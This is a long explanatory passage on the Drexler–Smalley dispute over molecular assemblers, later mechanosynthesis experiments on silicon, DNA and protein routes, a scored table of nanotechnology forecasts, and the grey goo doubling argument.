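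Drexler answered that assemblers would not generally handle lone atoms, and admitted that he had "sometimes used language that may suggest literal atom-by-atom construction". He now described moving reactive groups to within a tenth of a nanometre, with each reaction adding one or several atoms. The arm would use a set of specialised tools with a standard handle. Garfinkel thought this only restated the problem, since Drexler had not explained how a few tools could make a wide variety of products. Drexler said that organic chemists, living things and home workshops all make varied products with a few tools.

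They also argued about a ring of four carbon atoms. Rick Danheiser, another MIT chemist, had said that some parts of Drexler's mechanical computer could not exist. One part contained a ring like cyclobutadiene, which chemists regard as very unstable. Drexler explained that cyclobutadiene molecules react with each other, starting at only 25 degrees above absolute zero, but that a machine could prevent this by holding the rings apart. Garfinkel asked how a ring that disintegrated at 25 degrees could survive in a computer, but he had misunderstood, because the molecules pair up instead of falling apart. By Drexler's account, Danheiser agreed with him over the telephone.

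Drexler won that point, which is useful because chemists learn what is stable from molecules loose in a flask, and this can mislead them about molecules fixed in place. But his answer works only if the machine keeps other reactive molecules away from the ring, and Jones later listed keeping stray molecules out among the problems Drexler had not solved.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

By November 1997, Smalley was already talking about fat and sticky fingers. He had just given the keynote talk at a Foresight Institute conference when Pescovitz asked him, for *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, what stood in the way of universal assemblers. Smalley said that 10 or 20 atoms take part in a typical reaction and that each can move in three directions, so a machine placing an atom would have to control up to 60 separate movements, or "degrees of freedom". He said a robot finger could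 not do this by itself, but with a catalyst or enzyme at its tip, "I think you can do it."

Four years later, in *Scientific American*, Smalley made no such allowance. Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, posted long excerpts from the article to a mailing list and remarked that it had little new for people who knew Smalley's views.

1. The bonds at a reaction site depend on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby, of which there are between five and fifteen.
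2. To control the reaction, a machine must control every one of those atoms, and needs an arm for each.
3. The site is only about a nanometre across, and the arms also consist of atoms, so there is no room for them all. These are the fat fingers.
4. An atom will stick to the arm that carries it, so the arm will often be unable to release it in the right place. These are the sticky fingers.
5. Self-replicating mechanical nanobots are therefore impossible.

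Nearby atoms do affect a reaction, but that does not mean a machine has to hold each one. Bonds to their neighbours already keep most of them in place. Many reactions involve only two molecules, so a machine could fix one to a surface and bring up the other on a single tip. Freitas and Merkle pointed out that Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope.

Smalley's argument about stickiness fails because he said only that an arm "often" cannot let go. That leaves cases where it can, and a designer can choose those. Merkle and a colleague had calculated one in 1998. In Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, Merkle describes a tool that carries a reactive carbon atom to a pair of atoms on a diamond surface, where the carbon forms new bonds without crossing an energy barrier. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one of its two bonds to the carbon,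 and pulls away, which breaks the other and leaves the carbon on the diamond. This was a calculation, not an experiment, but it gave a specific way to avoid a problem that Smalley had called unavoidable.

Smalley's objections also didn't support a conclusion specifically about self-replication. As Freitas and Merkle noted, the fat and sticky fingers objections apply to mechanosynthesis whether or not the machine copies itself. If the objections were correct, they would rule out a nanofactory too, and Smalley's argument gives no other reason why self-replication would be impossible.

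### The rebuttal

Drexler and seven co-authors, including Freitas, Merkle and Hall, replied later in 2001. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow, posted the reply along with a separate one to Whitesides, as Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American* reported.

Their best argument was the ribosome. Ribosomes in every living cell build molecules to atomic precision by putting pieces in position, which would be impossible if fat and sticky fingers were fundamental problems. This soundly refutes what Smalley had written. It also shows that a machine can make a precise product without handling single atoms, since a ribosome works with whole amino acids. Freitas and Merkle later suggested copying this approach in a system in which ordinary chemistry would make parts of 10 to 100 atoms and machines would only join them. But the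 ribosome doesn't show that a machine could build diamond, and it is the sort of enzyme-like tool that Smalley had been willing to accept in 1997.

The co-authors also objected to Smalley's numbers. He had imagined a nanobot that placed up to a billion atoms a second, whereas *Nanosystems* proposed a million. At a billion, they said, a diamond-like machine would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. They thought Smalley had probably not understood the proposal, since his figure was a thousand times too high.

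The error doesn't affect the argument about fingers, which doesn't depend on speed, but it makes the machine sound much more alarming. Smalley calculated that one nanobot would take millions of years to make a mole of product (6 × 10²³ atoms, or 12 grams if they are carbon), but that if it copied itself, within a minute there would be enough nanobots to make a mole in a fraction of a millisecond. These figures fit a nanobot of a billion atoms that copies itself every second, since sixty doublings give about 10¹⁸ nanobots. At a million atoms a second, each doubling would take 1,000 seconds, and sixty doublings would take about 17 hours.

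### The letters of 2003

In April 2003, Drexler wrote Smalley an open letter accusing him of attacking a straw man, and sent copies to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. Drexler wrote that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, never manipulating individual atoms. This is true of his technical work, and even in the 1981 paper the arm held a molecular tool. But Drexler had admitted in 1990 that some of his language suggested otherwise. Smalley therefore had an excuse for getting the wrong idea from the popular writing, though less of one for still holding it nine years after *Nanosystems* was published.

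*Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letter in December, followed by Smalley's answer, a second letter from Drexler and a last one from Smalley. Baum introduced the exchange. Smalley apologised for any offence and was glad that they agreed about the fingers. He then claimed that the same argument ruled out positioning whole molecules, because controlling more atoms would take even more fingers. He was repeating the mistake, since the atoms in a molecule hold each other in place.

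He went on to enzymes, apparently because of a misreading. Drexler had written that "like enzymes and ribosomes, proposed assemblers neither have nor need" such fingers. He meant that enzymes manage without fingers and that assemblers would too. Smalley took him to mean that an assembler would have something like an enzyme as its tool, and agreed that such a tool could do precise chemistry. But where would the nanobot get its enzymes, he asked, and how would it know when one needed replacing? Over his two letters he built a new argument:

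1. Precise chemistry needs a tool very much like an enzyme.
2. Such a tool needs a liquid to work in, and for all known enzymes the liquid is water.
3. Chemistry in water can make little besides the materials of living things.
4. An assembler therefore could not make silicon, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on.

Smalley was wrong that enzymes need water. The Foresight Institute cited a 1984 paper in *Science*, published nineteen years before the exchange, in which Zaks and Klibanov found that many enzymes that normally work in water also work in organic solvents without it. Some, including lipase and alcohol dehydrogenase, can act on a vapour with no liquid present. Klibanov later wrote that water often causes unwanted side reactions, and that most compounds of interest to organic chemists do not dissolve in it. This evidence removes Smalley's objection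 but does not show that Drexler's machines would work, because the enzymes in these experiments were flexible proteins from living things and did not build diamond.

His claim that the tool must resemble an enzyme has more merit. The Foresight Institute accepted it, provided that "enzyme-like" was defined broadly enough. Drexler wrote that chemical groups fixed beside the reacting ones could reproduce the effects of a solvent and a catalyst. *Nature's Way*, a university course page, grants that cells get round the sticky fingers problem, but calls enzymes "ridiculously complicated" relative to what chemists understood about artificial catalysts. If so, the tools would be hard to design, but not necessarily impossible.

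It was also odd for Smalley in particular to insist on water. *Why did Smalley change his mind?*, a post by a reader, MartinBaldan, on the Foresight website, quotes an address that Smalley seems to have given in December 1996. In it, he asked his audience to imagine building with atomic perfection "on the dry side, without water and living cells", and was confident that people would learn to do it. He did not say in the quoted passages that a robot arm would do the building, and he was making carbon nanotubes by ordinary chemical means, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. Still, in 2003 he treated precise chemistry without water as close to fantasy, and did not mention that he had once urged people to develop it.

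In his second letter, Drexler changed the subject from nanobots to nanofactories, which would contain no enzymes. Computers, conveyors and spare parts would handle the errors and breakdowns Smalley had asked about. This was a reasonable answer to those questions and relevant to the fear of runaway machines. But it did not answer the chemical objection, because the smallest devices in a nanofactory would still have to do mechanosynthesis. Smalley had written, "Please tell us about this new chemistry", and Drexler replied with general principles and a reference to *Nanosystems*. The only specific reaction in the feature is in the caption to his illustration of the tool that twists and pulls away from its carbon atom, and neither man discussed it.

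### Why ordinary chemistry works

In his final letter, Smalley made a more abstract version of the argument about fingers. He argued that molecules have to follow a particular path through a "many-dimensional hyperspace" to react in the right way, and that an arm that can move in only a few directions could not guide them along it.

Jones showed what was wrong with this in Soft Machines' *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* He describes a landscape in which each point represents one arrangement of all the atoms, and height represents energy. The starting molecules are at the bottom of one valley and the products at the bottom of another, with a mountain pass between them. A full map would need a dimension for every direction in which every atom can move, but molecules in a flask cross this vast space without a guide. They go through the pass because nearly every other route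 takes far more energy. If precise reactions needed a guide, ordinary chemistry would be impossible too. Fixing one molecule to a surface and the other to a tip leaves fewer ways for the atoms to move, which should make the right path easier to follow.

Jones also cited an experiment by Hla and colleagues, who used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to make biphenyl from two molecules of iodobenzene, each a ring of six carbon atoms with an iodine atom attached. They prepared the molecules, then pushed them together with the tip and joined the rings. Jones suspected that anyone who accepted Smalley's argument would have called this reaction impossible.

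He added two caveats. The experiment took place at 20 kelvin, about 250 degrees below the freezing point of water, presumably to keep the molecules in place. Pushing the molecules together was also not enough to make them react, so the experimenters had to use the tip to add and remove electrons. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that building molecules by position is impossible in general, but weak evidence for a factory that would work at room temperature and rely on mechanical movement alone.

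### How long is the list of reactions?

Smalley's last letter also contained his best objection. He agreed that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but said they would usually not react in the intended way. Drexler had suggested that the designer should then change the conditions or try to make something else. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

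Jones's landscape shows why this objection survives. Usually there are other passes, a little higher than the main one, that lead to unwanted products. If an unwanted pass is higher by an energy ΔE, then the ratio of wrong reactions to right ones is roughly

wrong / right ≈ e^(−ΔE/kT)

where kT is the thermal energy from the calculation of the arm's wobble. A chemist is often happy with one wrong molecule in twenty, which needs a ΔE of only about 3 kT, and can throw the wrong ones away. An assembler has to add each piece to the same object. With a failure rate of one in twenty, only about one object in 170 would be free of faults after a hundred steps. For Drexler's minimal assembler, with its limit of one error in 10⁸ operations, ΔE has to be about 18 kT.

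A margin of 18 kT is not absurd, since breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 140 kT. Drexler also had a good argument that positioning would prevent most side reactions, because molecules that never meet cannot react. But he claimed the reliability of a digital computer only for "suitably chosen reactants", and Smalley was asking how many such reactants there were. The success of ordinary chemistry does not answer that question, because ordinary chemistry works with a much smaller margin.

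By 2003, Merkle and his colleagues had published calculations for several tools that would remove hydrogen from a diamond surface or add carbon to it. The list of reactions was short, though nobody had shown that it had to stay short. Whether a few reactions are enough depends on what the machine is meant to build. A ribosome uses a single kind of bond to join twenty kinds of amino acid, and makes an enormous range of proteins. A few reactions might likewise be enough for a factory that built everything from diamond, but they would not be enough for the near-universal assembler described in *Engines of Creation*.

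Moriarty makes the same distinction. He doubted that the method would extend to every material, but in an interview reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he called the choice of system in *Nanosystems* careful and clever.

The quarrel over the burden of proof was older than the letters. Garfinkel had complained in 1990 that a critic could not win, because if he found a mistake in one arrangement of atoms, Drexler could propose another. Freitas and Merkle, looking at the same problem from the other side, argued that one workable design proves a machine feasible, but proving it impossible requires ruling out every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. This was a fair criticism of Smalley, who had said "never" without offering anything like a proof.

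People need not believe in the machine just because nobody has refuted it. Smalley could have said only that nobody had yet shown enough reliable reactions, and it would then have been up to Drexler to produce them. Instead, he wrote that Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy meant he "implicitly" agreed the idea could not work. That is a bad inference, because people often fail to provide a plan for something that later turns out to be possible.

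### An appeal to frightened children

Smalley ended his letter by describing a talk he had given a few weeks earlier to about 700 school students near Houston. The students had been asked to write an essay on "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and he read the best thirty. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers seemed to him deeply worried about the future. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. He asked other chemists to help him reassure them that such nanobots would never exist.

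The children's fear may have been a good reason to speak up, but it doesn't affect whether a tool can place carbon atoms on diamond. Whether Smalley was right to reassure them depends on whether the machines are impossible, which was the point in dispute. He also blamed Drexler's circle for the fear without considering how much of it came from novels and newspapers.

Drexler argued from consequences too. He called the belief that molecular manufacturing was infeasible a "dangerous illusion", and warned that false reassurance would bring a backlash against Smalley's colleagues. His warning may be right if the technology is feasible, but it is not evidence of feasibility. Both men cared about what the public would do if it believed the other, which probably made each less willing to concede a technical point.

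### How observers judged it

Most observers who examined the technical details thought Smalley had argued badly, even when they shared his doubts. Moriarty said that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis and that his objections to its physical chemistry were flawed, although he had raised other important criticisms. Jones wrote in another Soft Machines post that Smalley had not delivered the knock-out punch sceptics hoped for. A friend of Jones's at the University of Pennsylvania had asked a class of second-year students to study the exchange and pick a winner, and an overwhelming majority chose Drexler. Their vote shows who was more persuasive, but second-year students were hardly in a position to judge the chemistry. Jones himself still saw rational grounds for doubting Drexler's machines.

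Drexler's supporters claimed much more. Kurzweil (2003), an inventor and futurist, wrote in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that nobody had found a serious flaw in the assembler, and that Smalley's last letter offered few specifics and many metaphors. The complaint about metaphor is fair. But Kurzweil also reduced Smalley's case to the claim that what does not exist today is impossible, a fallacy he said he also met among critics of artificial intelligence. Smalley did come close to that fallacy at the end, when he treated the lack of a working strategy as an admission of defeat, but his question about reliable reactions did not involve it. The Foresight Institute announced that Smalley had conceded "the central scientific issue", and called the idea of scientific evidence against molecular nanotechnology an urban legend among chemists. Smalley had conceded only that a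 machine could do precise chemistry without fingers if it had something like an enzyme instead.

Other readers wanted a better critic than Smalley. One who had spent days studying whether Drexler's proposals were feasible commented at Soft Machines on a later correspondence between Moriarty and Phoenix. He called Moriarty's letters the first solid technical criticism he had seen, and complained that he could not tell from Smalley's line about pushing a boy and a girl together where to look for a flaw in Freitas and Merkle's calculations. Moriarty knew where to look, and he later obtained funding to try some of the reactions in his own laboratory.

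## What has been built since, and how did the forecasts fare?

When Drexler and Smalley stopped arguing in 2003, nobody had used a purpose-made molecular tool to break a chemical bond by movement alone. A company in Ottawa has now tried such reactions more than 700 times, and most have worked. It works in a vacuum, usually at about four degrees above absolute zero, and its largest pattern contains 18 carbon atoms. This is good evidence that mechanosynthesis is possible, but no laboratory is close to building a machine that makes large products or copies of itself.

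### Sliding atoms and breaking bonds

In 1989 physicists at IBM wrote the company's initials in 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp metal needle just above a surface and measures the current that crosses the gap. If the operator lowers the needle slightly, the needle attracts an atom strongly enough to drag it along. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so the atoms only rested on the cold metal. The team had put atoms where it wanted them, as Feynman had imagined, but had not joined them together.

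Physicists soon learned to break bonds too. They coat silicon with hydrogen, knock off chosen hydrogen atoms with electrons from the needle, and then use a gas to supply phosphorus or arsenic to the gaps. This method has produced transistors that depend on a single atom (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*). But the gas molecules land at random angles, and the method places only a few elements precisely.

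In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), Moriarty said that microscopists had mostly slid atoms and molecules around and had seldom joined them. One group had swapped a tin atom on a microscope's tip for a silicon atom in a surface. Nobody had built a three-dimensional object one atom at a time while controlling each atom's path, the method *Nanosystems* describes.

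### An argument about one tool

The first detailed dispute over how to go further was about a tool for building diamond. Its working end was a small cage-shaped molecule carrying two carbon atoms, which it would leave on a diamond surface. A microscope cannot grip a single molecule, so the tool needed a handle. In *How To Make a Nanodiamond*, Freitas proposed standing the molecules tip-down on a surface and growing diamond around each one from a carbon-bearing gas until the diamond formed a handle big enough to grip.

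Late in 2004, Phoenix asked Moriarty to expand on some of his public criticisms, and Moriarty sent him an eight-page letter. Jones explained in Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* that Moriarty questioned whether the handle would grow in the right shape. It had to be an upside-down pyramid, narrow at the molecule and wide at the other end. Phoenix had written that experimenters had already grown diamond on other molecules in this way. Moriarty replied that they had grown crystals from seed molecules, but not upside-down pyramids.

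Phoenix pointed out that Freitas had a second method, in which the operator would lower a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and pluck it off the surface. Moriarty replied that Freitas himself had called the result an "inferior tool", because nobody could control how many molecules stuck to the tip, or at what angle. That is a serious defect in a tool meant to place atoms precisely, though perhaps not a fatal one in a first experiment.

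Jones published the correspondence, which had grown to 56 pages, in January 2005. In it, Moriarty had set out a basic sequence of seven steps, in which the machine puts one tool down and picks up another, and he thought it far beyond what any laboratory could do. He also worried about reliability, because the best tool in Freitas and Merkle's simulations worked about 20 per cent of the time. At that rate, ten placements in a row would succeed about once in ten million attempts.

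They also disagreed about what counted as mechanosynthesis. Phoenix accepted a bare microscope tip as a molecular tool, while Moriarty insisted on a tip with a known chemical structure, because *Nanosystems* requires one. Japanese physicists had already lifted single atoms by pressing a bare tip on them, but the stricter definition is more useful here because a builder who does not know which atoms are at the end of one tool cannot expect the next to behave the same way. Moriarty noted in the comments on Soft Machines that nobody had demonstrated the most basic tool in the book, a pair of carbon atoms that pulls a hydrogen atom off a surface.

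A reader named Hal defended one of the book's drawings, in which two tools approach the same carbon atom at right angles. Moriarty had objected that even a tip with a radius of one nanometre would be too blunt. Hal replied that Drexler was describing a mature technology, so a critic had to show that sharper tips would never exist. Hal was right about the purpose of the drawing, but Moriarty was looking for something he could try in his own laboratory and did not find it in the book.

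Moriarty and Freitas then agreed to continue in private, as collaborators. Moriarty said the exchange had made him a firmer critic of molecular manufacturing, but that he would attempt one or two steps if somebody found a plausible mechanism. He warned that a single successful cycle would not "open the flood gates", because *Nanosystems* gave no strategy for getting from the first vacuum-built parts to the later stages.

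### What British money bought

At the Nottingham debate in 2005, according to IEEE Spectrum, Moriarty asked the supporters to confirm that nobody had done even one mechanosynthesis experiment. He then applied for money to do some. The Nanofactory Collaboration announced in a press release that Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council would fund his project, "Digital Matter? Towards Mechanised Mechanosynthesis", with experiments starting in October 2008.

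The council also paid for work on a "matter compiler", a machine that would turn computer instructions into molecules. Foresight Institute's *UK takes lead in the nanotechnology that matters* describes three of the projects. Rasmita Raval's team at Liverpool wanted to extend microscope manipulation into three dimensions, Harris Makatsoris's team at Brunel wanted a programming language for the machine, and Andrew Turberfield's team at Oxford planned to imitate the ribosome. On Soft Machines, Jones gave an example of the instructions such a machine would need: uncap a point on a surface, fetch a building block, move it there, bond it, and cap the surface again.

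Nobody built a matter compiler. IEEE Spectrum reported that Moriarty's work on diamond was going badly and his work on silicon somewhat better. By 2014 he considered silicon the more promising material, because large, flat areas with few defects are easier to prepare in silicon. The harder problem was the microscope tip, since experimenters could not reliably control which atoms were at its end or restore them after a reaction. His group published a paper in 2012 on how the state of the tip changes images of silicon, and another on fixing the orientation of a single carbon-60 molecule on a tip. Moriarty was still asking whether anyone could ever build a matter compiler in *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit*, a grant application that Moriarty, Jarvis and colleagues (2015) posted online. The British funding therefore led to a better understanding of the tip problem, which was worth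 having, but not to the diamond reactions that Freitas and Merkle wanted.

### Turning the microscope upside down

CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa, avoided the problem of the tip by reversing the microscope. It replaced the usual sharp needle with a silicon chip that has a flat, clean top tens of nanometres across. Tall molecules stand well apart on the surface opposite, and each one acts as a needle that images the chip and can also react with it. Chemists make the molecules in a flask, so the experimenters know exactly which atoms are at the tip. They can inspect the result of a reaction by moving to a fresh molecule. The Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government fund the work, and Freitas and Merkle have co-written papers on it.

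Each tool has three legs that bond to the surface, a rigid cage, and a pair of carbon atoms at the top, capped by a protective iodine atom. Barrera and colleagues used such a tool to remove a hydrogen atom from the chip.

1. They knocked the iodine off with a voltage, leaving the end carbon atom highly reactive.
2. They lined up the tool with a chosen hydrogen atom and set the voltage to zero.
3. They moved the chip towards the tool, drew it back and took a new image.
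4. If nothing had changed, they repeated the movement, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time.

They calculated that the hydrogen's energy is about 2 electronvolts lower on the carbon than on the silicon, but that a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps it on the silicon while the two are far apart. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, heat will practically never carry an atom over such a barrier. As the chip approaches, the barrier disappears and the hydrogen crosses, as it did in 27 of 28 trials. Moriarty had called this tool undemonstrated twenty years earlier, though he had asked for the experiment on diamond and CBN used silicon.

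Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then used the same tool to leave its pair of carbon atoms on the chip (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried this on bare silicon and also removed silicon atoms (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*).

| Operation | Surface | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
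| Remove one hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 4 K | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Add a pair of carbon atoms | Bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove silicon, with a redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| Remove silicon, with a redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 77 K | 100 of 100 |
| Add a pair of carbon atoms at a prepared site | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
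| Add a second pair beside the first | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Lengthen one pair to a chain of four | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Lengthen the other pair | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |

The same tool did much better on the coated surface because the experimenters had first removed two hydrogen atoms, which left the carbon only one convenient place to bond. On bare silicon the carbon could bond in several ways, and the tool often pulled a silicon atom out instead. Blue and colleagues made use of this fault. They replaced the germanium atom under the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which made the bond there about 5 per cent stronger, and after that the tool always removed silicon. They attribute the change to swapping that one atom, although they had also shortened the tool's legs.

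Cowie and colleagues used these reactions to make an X from nine carbon pairs, and Blue and colleagues used them to cut an L about ten silicon atoms in size. The carbon patterns lasted for days or weeks when kept cold. CBN has now carried out on silicon several of the early steps that the Nanofactory Collaboration listed for diamond in the previous decade, including repeated operations at one spot, but it has not built a solid three-dimensional object.

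### How far this is from a factory

The gap is easiest to measure in error rates. The carbon experiments on coated silicon went wrong in 24 of 351 attempts, or about 7 per cent. That rate would have to fall by a factor of about seven million to meet the limit of one in 10⁸ for Drexler's minimal assembler. The tool that removes silicon never failed in 163 attempts, but a tool that failed nearly 2 per cent of the time would have a one-in-twenty chance of doing as well. CBN would need about 300 million attempts without a failure to show an error rate below one in 10⁸ with the same confidence. Some of the 163 removals also dislodged a second silicon atom, which the experimenters had to pick up afterwards. This was a useful first case of error correction, but it also means that "perfect" describes the type of reaction and not always the finished surface.

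Drexler's arm would also be much larger, with about four million atoms, over 200,000 times as many as the largest carbon pattern. Even if one microscope could place a pair of carbon atoms every second, it would need around 8 × 10¹⁷ years to make a kilogram of diamond. Drexler's plan depends on vast numbers of small devices working at once, and CBN has not built one.

CBN's apparatus also cannot copy any part of itself. Each tool works once, and the experimenters then move to another. Chemists have to make the tools by ordinary methods. A tool molecule has more than forty atoms of several elements and is more complicated than anything the tools have made so far.

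There are two further reasons for caution. CBN has filed patents and keeps most of the underlying data as company property. Most of its experiments also took place in the extreme cold and vacuum in which even Jones could imagine rigid machinery working, though the successful removals at 77 K were done at a somewhat higher temperature. None of the experiments tests whether a machine with many moving parts would work at room temperature.

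### Building with DNA and proteins

The soft route has produced larger structures and more uses. In DNA origami, which the American computer scientist Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, many short strands of DNA pin one long strand into a chosen shape. Enormous numbers of copies form at once in a test tube, so this route already has the parallel production that microscopes lack.

It has trouble with size and strength instead. Adam Marblestone, then at MIT, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014) that researchers were working at a scale of a few tens of nanometres, and that even small amounts of DNA were very expensive. He still thought biological molecules were the most promising way forward. Moriarty explained that strength is difficult because the pieces have to bind weakly at first, so they can slide into place, and strongly later, so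 the product holds together. He added that nobody had much idea how to get from structures of 20 nanometres to one millimetre, an increase in volume of about 10¹⁴ times.

Chemists have also made molecules that move. By 2003 Kurzweil could list a chemically powered motor of 78 atoms and a light-powered one of 58. The second came from the Dutch chemist Ben Feringa, who later shared a Nobel Prize for such work. Kurzweil counted both motors as support for every part of Drexler's design. They show that small molecules can turn in a controlled way, but not that they can pick up a part and put it somewhere. The DNA machinery that Turberfield and his colleagues reported in 2016 comes closer, since it joins building blocks in a programmed order. But it makes chains, as a ribosome does, and cannot make a stiff machine or a copy of itself.

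The clearest success on this route is protein design. DeepMind's AlphaFold program now predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well, and David Baker's group at the University of Washington uses AI to design proteins that do not exist in nature. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for both achievements. Researchers have therefore achieved the first step in Drexler's 1981 argument more fully than he could have shown at the time, but no one has taken the last step, from proteins to hard, dry machines, any further than he did.

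The 2007 roadmap from Battelle and the Foresight Nanotech Institute did not close that gap. In an interview quoted in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, Jones called it a good list of what needed doing, but without much detail about how. He also said little had come of his six challenges. He credited Nanorex's software with some progress on the first three until about 2008, but knew of none on the motor or the molecular valve. James Lewis of the Foresight Institute, a supporter, agreed that the issues were largely unanswered. Almost seven years after the roadmap, he wrote that nobody had updated it or published a detailed path from DNA structures to nanofactories.

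Supporters have since produced more plans. The Nanofactory Collaboration reports that the first comprehensive path to a working nanofactory came out in 2025. Drexler has launched MSEP.one, free software for designing molecular machine parts, and hopes that volunteers will use it to build up a library of components and eventually a whole factory. At launch it handled diamond-like parts, which suit the machines Drexler wants, but not proteins, which laboratories can actually make to order. The software may help to answer Jones's complaint that nobody had modelled the parts properly, but designs that pass a simulation still need a machine that can build them.

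### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecaster | Forecast | Condition | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler (1986) | Assemblers in ten to fifty years | None | Open until 2036; none in sight |
| Smalley (2001) | Never | None | Not refuted, but no date could confirm it |
| Kurzweil (2003) | "Full-scale nanotechnology" in the 2020s | None | Three years left; almost certainly wrong |
| Drexler and Phoenix | A decade might be enough | Funding and agreement | Condition not met |
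| Jones | Fifteen years is too soon | None | Right so far |
| Marblestone (2014) | Dangers from molecular manufacturing extremely unlikely within ten years | None | Right |
| Moriarty (2014) | Small 3D objects, atom by atom, in about thirty years; nothing more advanced before then | If things go well | Open until about 2044; first steps done |
| Ben Snodin (2022) | 4 to 5 per cent chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 | None | Open |

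Kurzweil's forecast is the worst of these. He expected nanotechnology to replace the machinery that stores and reads genes in our cells, reasoning partly from a trend in which machine parts shrink by a factor of four in each dimension every decade. He was right that electronic parts would be well under 100 nanometres by now. But chipmakers print those parts with light, and nobody learns to place reactive molecules by printing finer lines, so the trend did not support his forecast about nanotechnology.

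The sceptics have done better, partly because they had the easier task. Someone who predicts that a difficult machine won't be built soon will usually be right. Moriarty took more of a risk by naming something that might happen, and CBN's results suggest that his estimate of thirty years may turn out too long for very small objects. They provide little evidence about his view that factories are much further off.

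Snodin, a researcher with a doctorate in a relevant field, called his own numbers very unstable. His middle estimate for the arrival of advanced nanotechnology, if it is feasible at all, was 2110. Well over half of his 4 to 5 per cent probability for 2040 depended on transformative AI coming first. Such a low probability is hard to test. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the technology does not arrive by 2040, a forecast of 4.5 per cent scores about 0.002 and a flat "no" scores 0, which is almost the same. If it does arrive, they score about 0.91 and 1. Only a long series of such forecasts could show whether the forecaster can distinguish a 5 per cent chance from no chance.

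The statement by Drexler and Phoenix is harder still to score. It predicted what would happen if funders paid and researchers agreed, and those conditions were not met. Why the money did not come is a separate dispute. The forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted, and could remain so indefinitely. It would have been more useful if Drexler and Phoenix had said how much money they meant, who had to agree, and what a funded team should have achieved after two or three years. CBN offers a partial test, since it has had public and private money and has carried out some of the early reactions. But it is one company pursuing one route, and its results can't show whether a larger programme would have finished in ten years or in sixty.

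The lack of a nanofactory does not prove Smalley right either. We would also lack one if the machine were possible but needed another century, or if too few people had tried to build it. Its absence should mainly change the minds of people who believed the early timetables. Someone who began with an even chance that the technology was feasible, and who thought that, if so, it had a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2026, should now put the chance that it is feasible at about 49 per cent. Someone who began with the same even chance but put the chance of arrival at 80 per cent should now be down to about 17 per cent.

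Smalley's arguments have fared poorly in the laboratory. CBN's tools do precise chemistry with one tip in a vacuum, without water or anything like an enzyme, and an up-and-down movement is enough to guide the atoms. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for readers interested in cryonics, points out that Drexler never denied the need for many reactions, specialised tools, error correction and automation. That is true, but those are still missing. Smalley's best question was how many reactions would work reliably, and CBN's list so far has four: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding carbon to silicon, and adding carbon to carbon.

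## How was the danger of runaway replicators assessed?

The fear of grey goo comes from a short calculation in *Engines of Creation*. Drexler meant it to show how productive assemblers could be, but it also showed how fast they might multiply out of control. In 2000 Freitas worked out what would slow such machines down, and in 2004 Phoenix and Drexler argued that nobody would need to build them. Both improved on the original argument, but an essay, a novel and newspaper headlines had already made the original famous.

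### The doubling argument

Drexler imagined a replicator with several arms, a tape of instructions and a simple computer. He counted fewer than 150 million atoms and assumed a billion to be safe. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, the machine handles a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes. Each copy then makes copies too. Starting from one machine, the number after t seconds is

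N = 2^(t/1000)

If the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds, one machine becomes about 69 billion (2^36) in ten hours. If only the original machine made copies, there would be 36 new ones.

If their atoms were carbon, those 69 billion machines would together weigh about 1.4 milligrams. By the same formula, the population would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and more than the Earth within two days. Drexler pointed this out himself, and added that the bottle of chemicals they were floating in would run dry long before then.

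The bottle supplies what the formula leaves out, namely the right ingredients and a source of energy within reach. Outside the bottle, the replicator would have to break down leaves, wood and soil, extract energy from them, and get rid of its waste heat. A machine that could do this would be much harder to design than one that works only in a bottle. Each doubling also uses as much material as all the earlier ones together, so a shortage can appear very suddenly.

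Drexler's safety margin also understates the danger. He assumed that an assembler would have a billion atoms instead of 150 million, which is cautious when judging whether assemblers would be productive. But the smaller machine would be more dangerous, because it would copy itself in 150 seconds.

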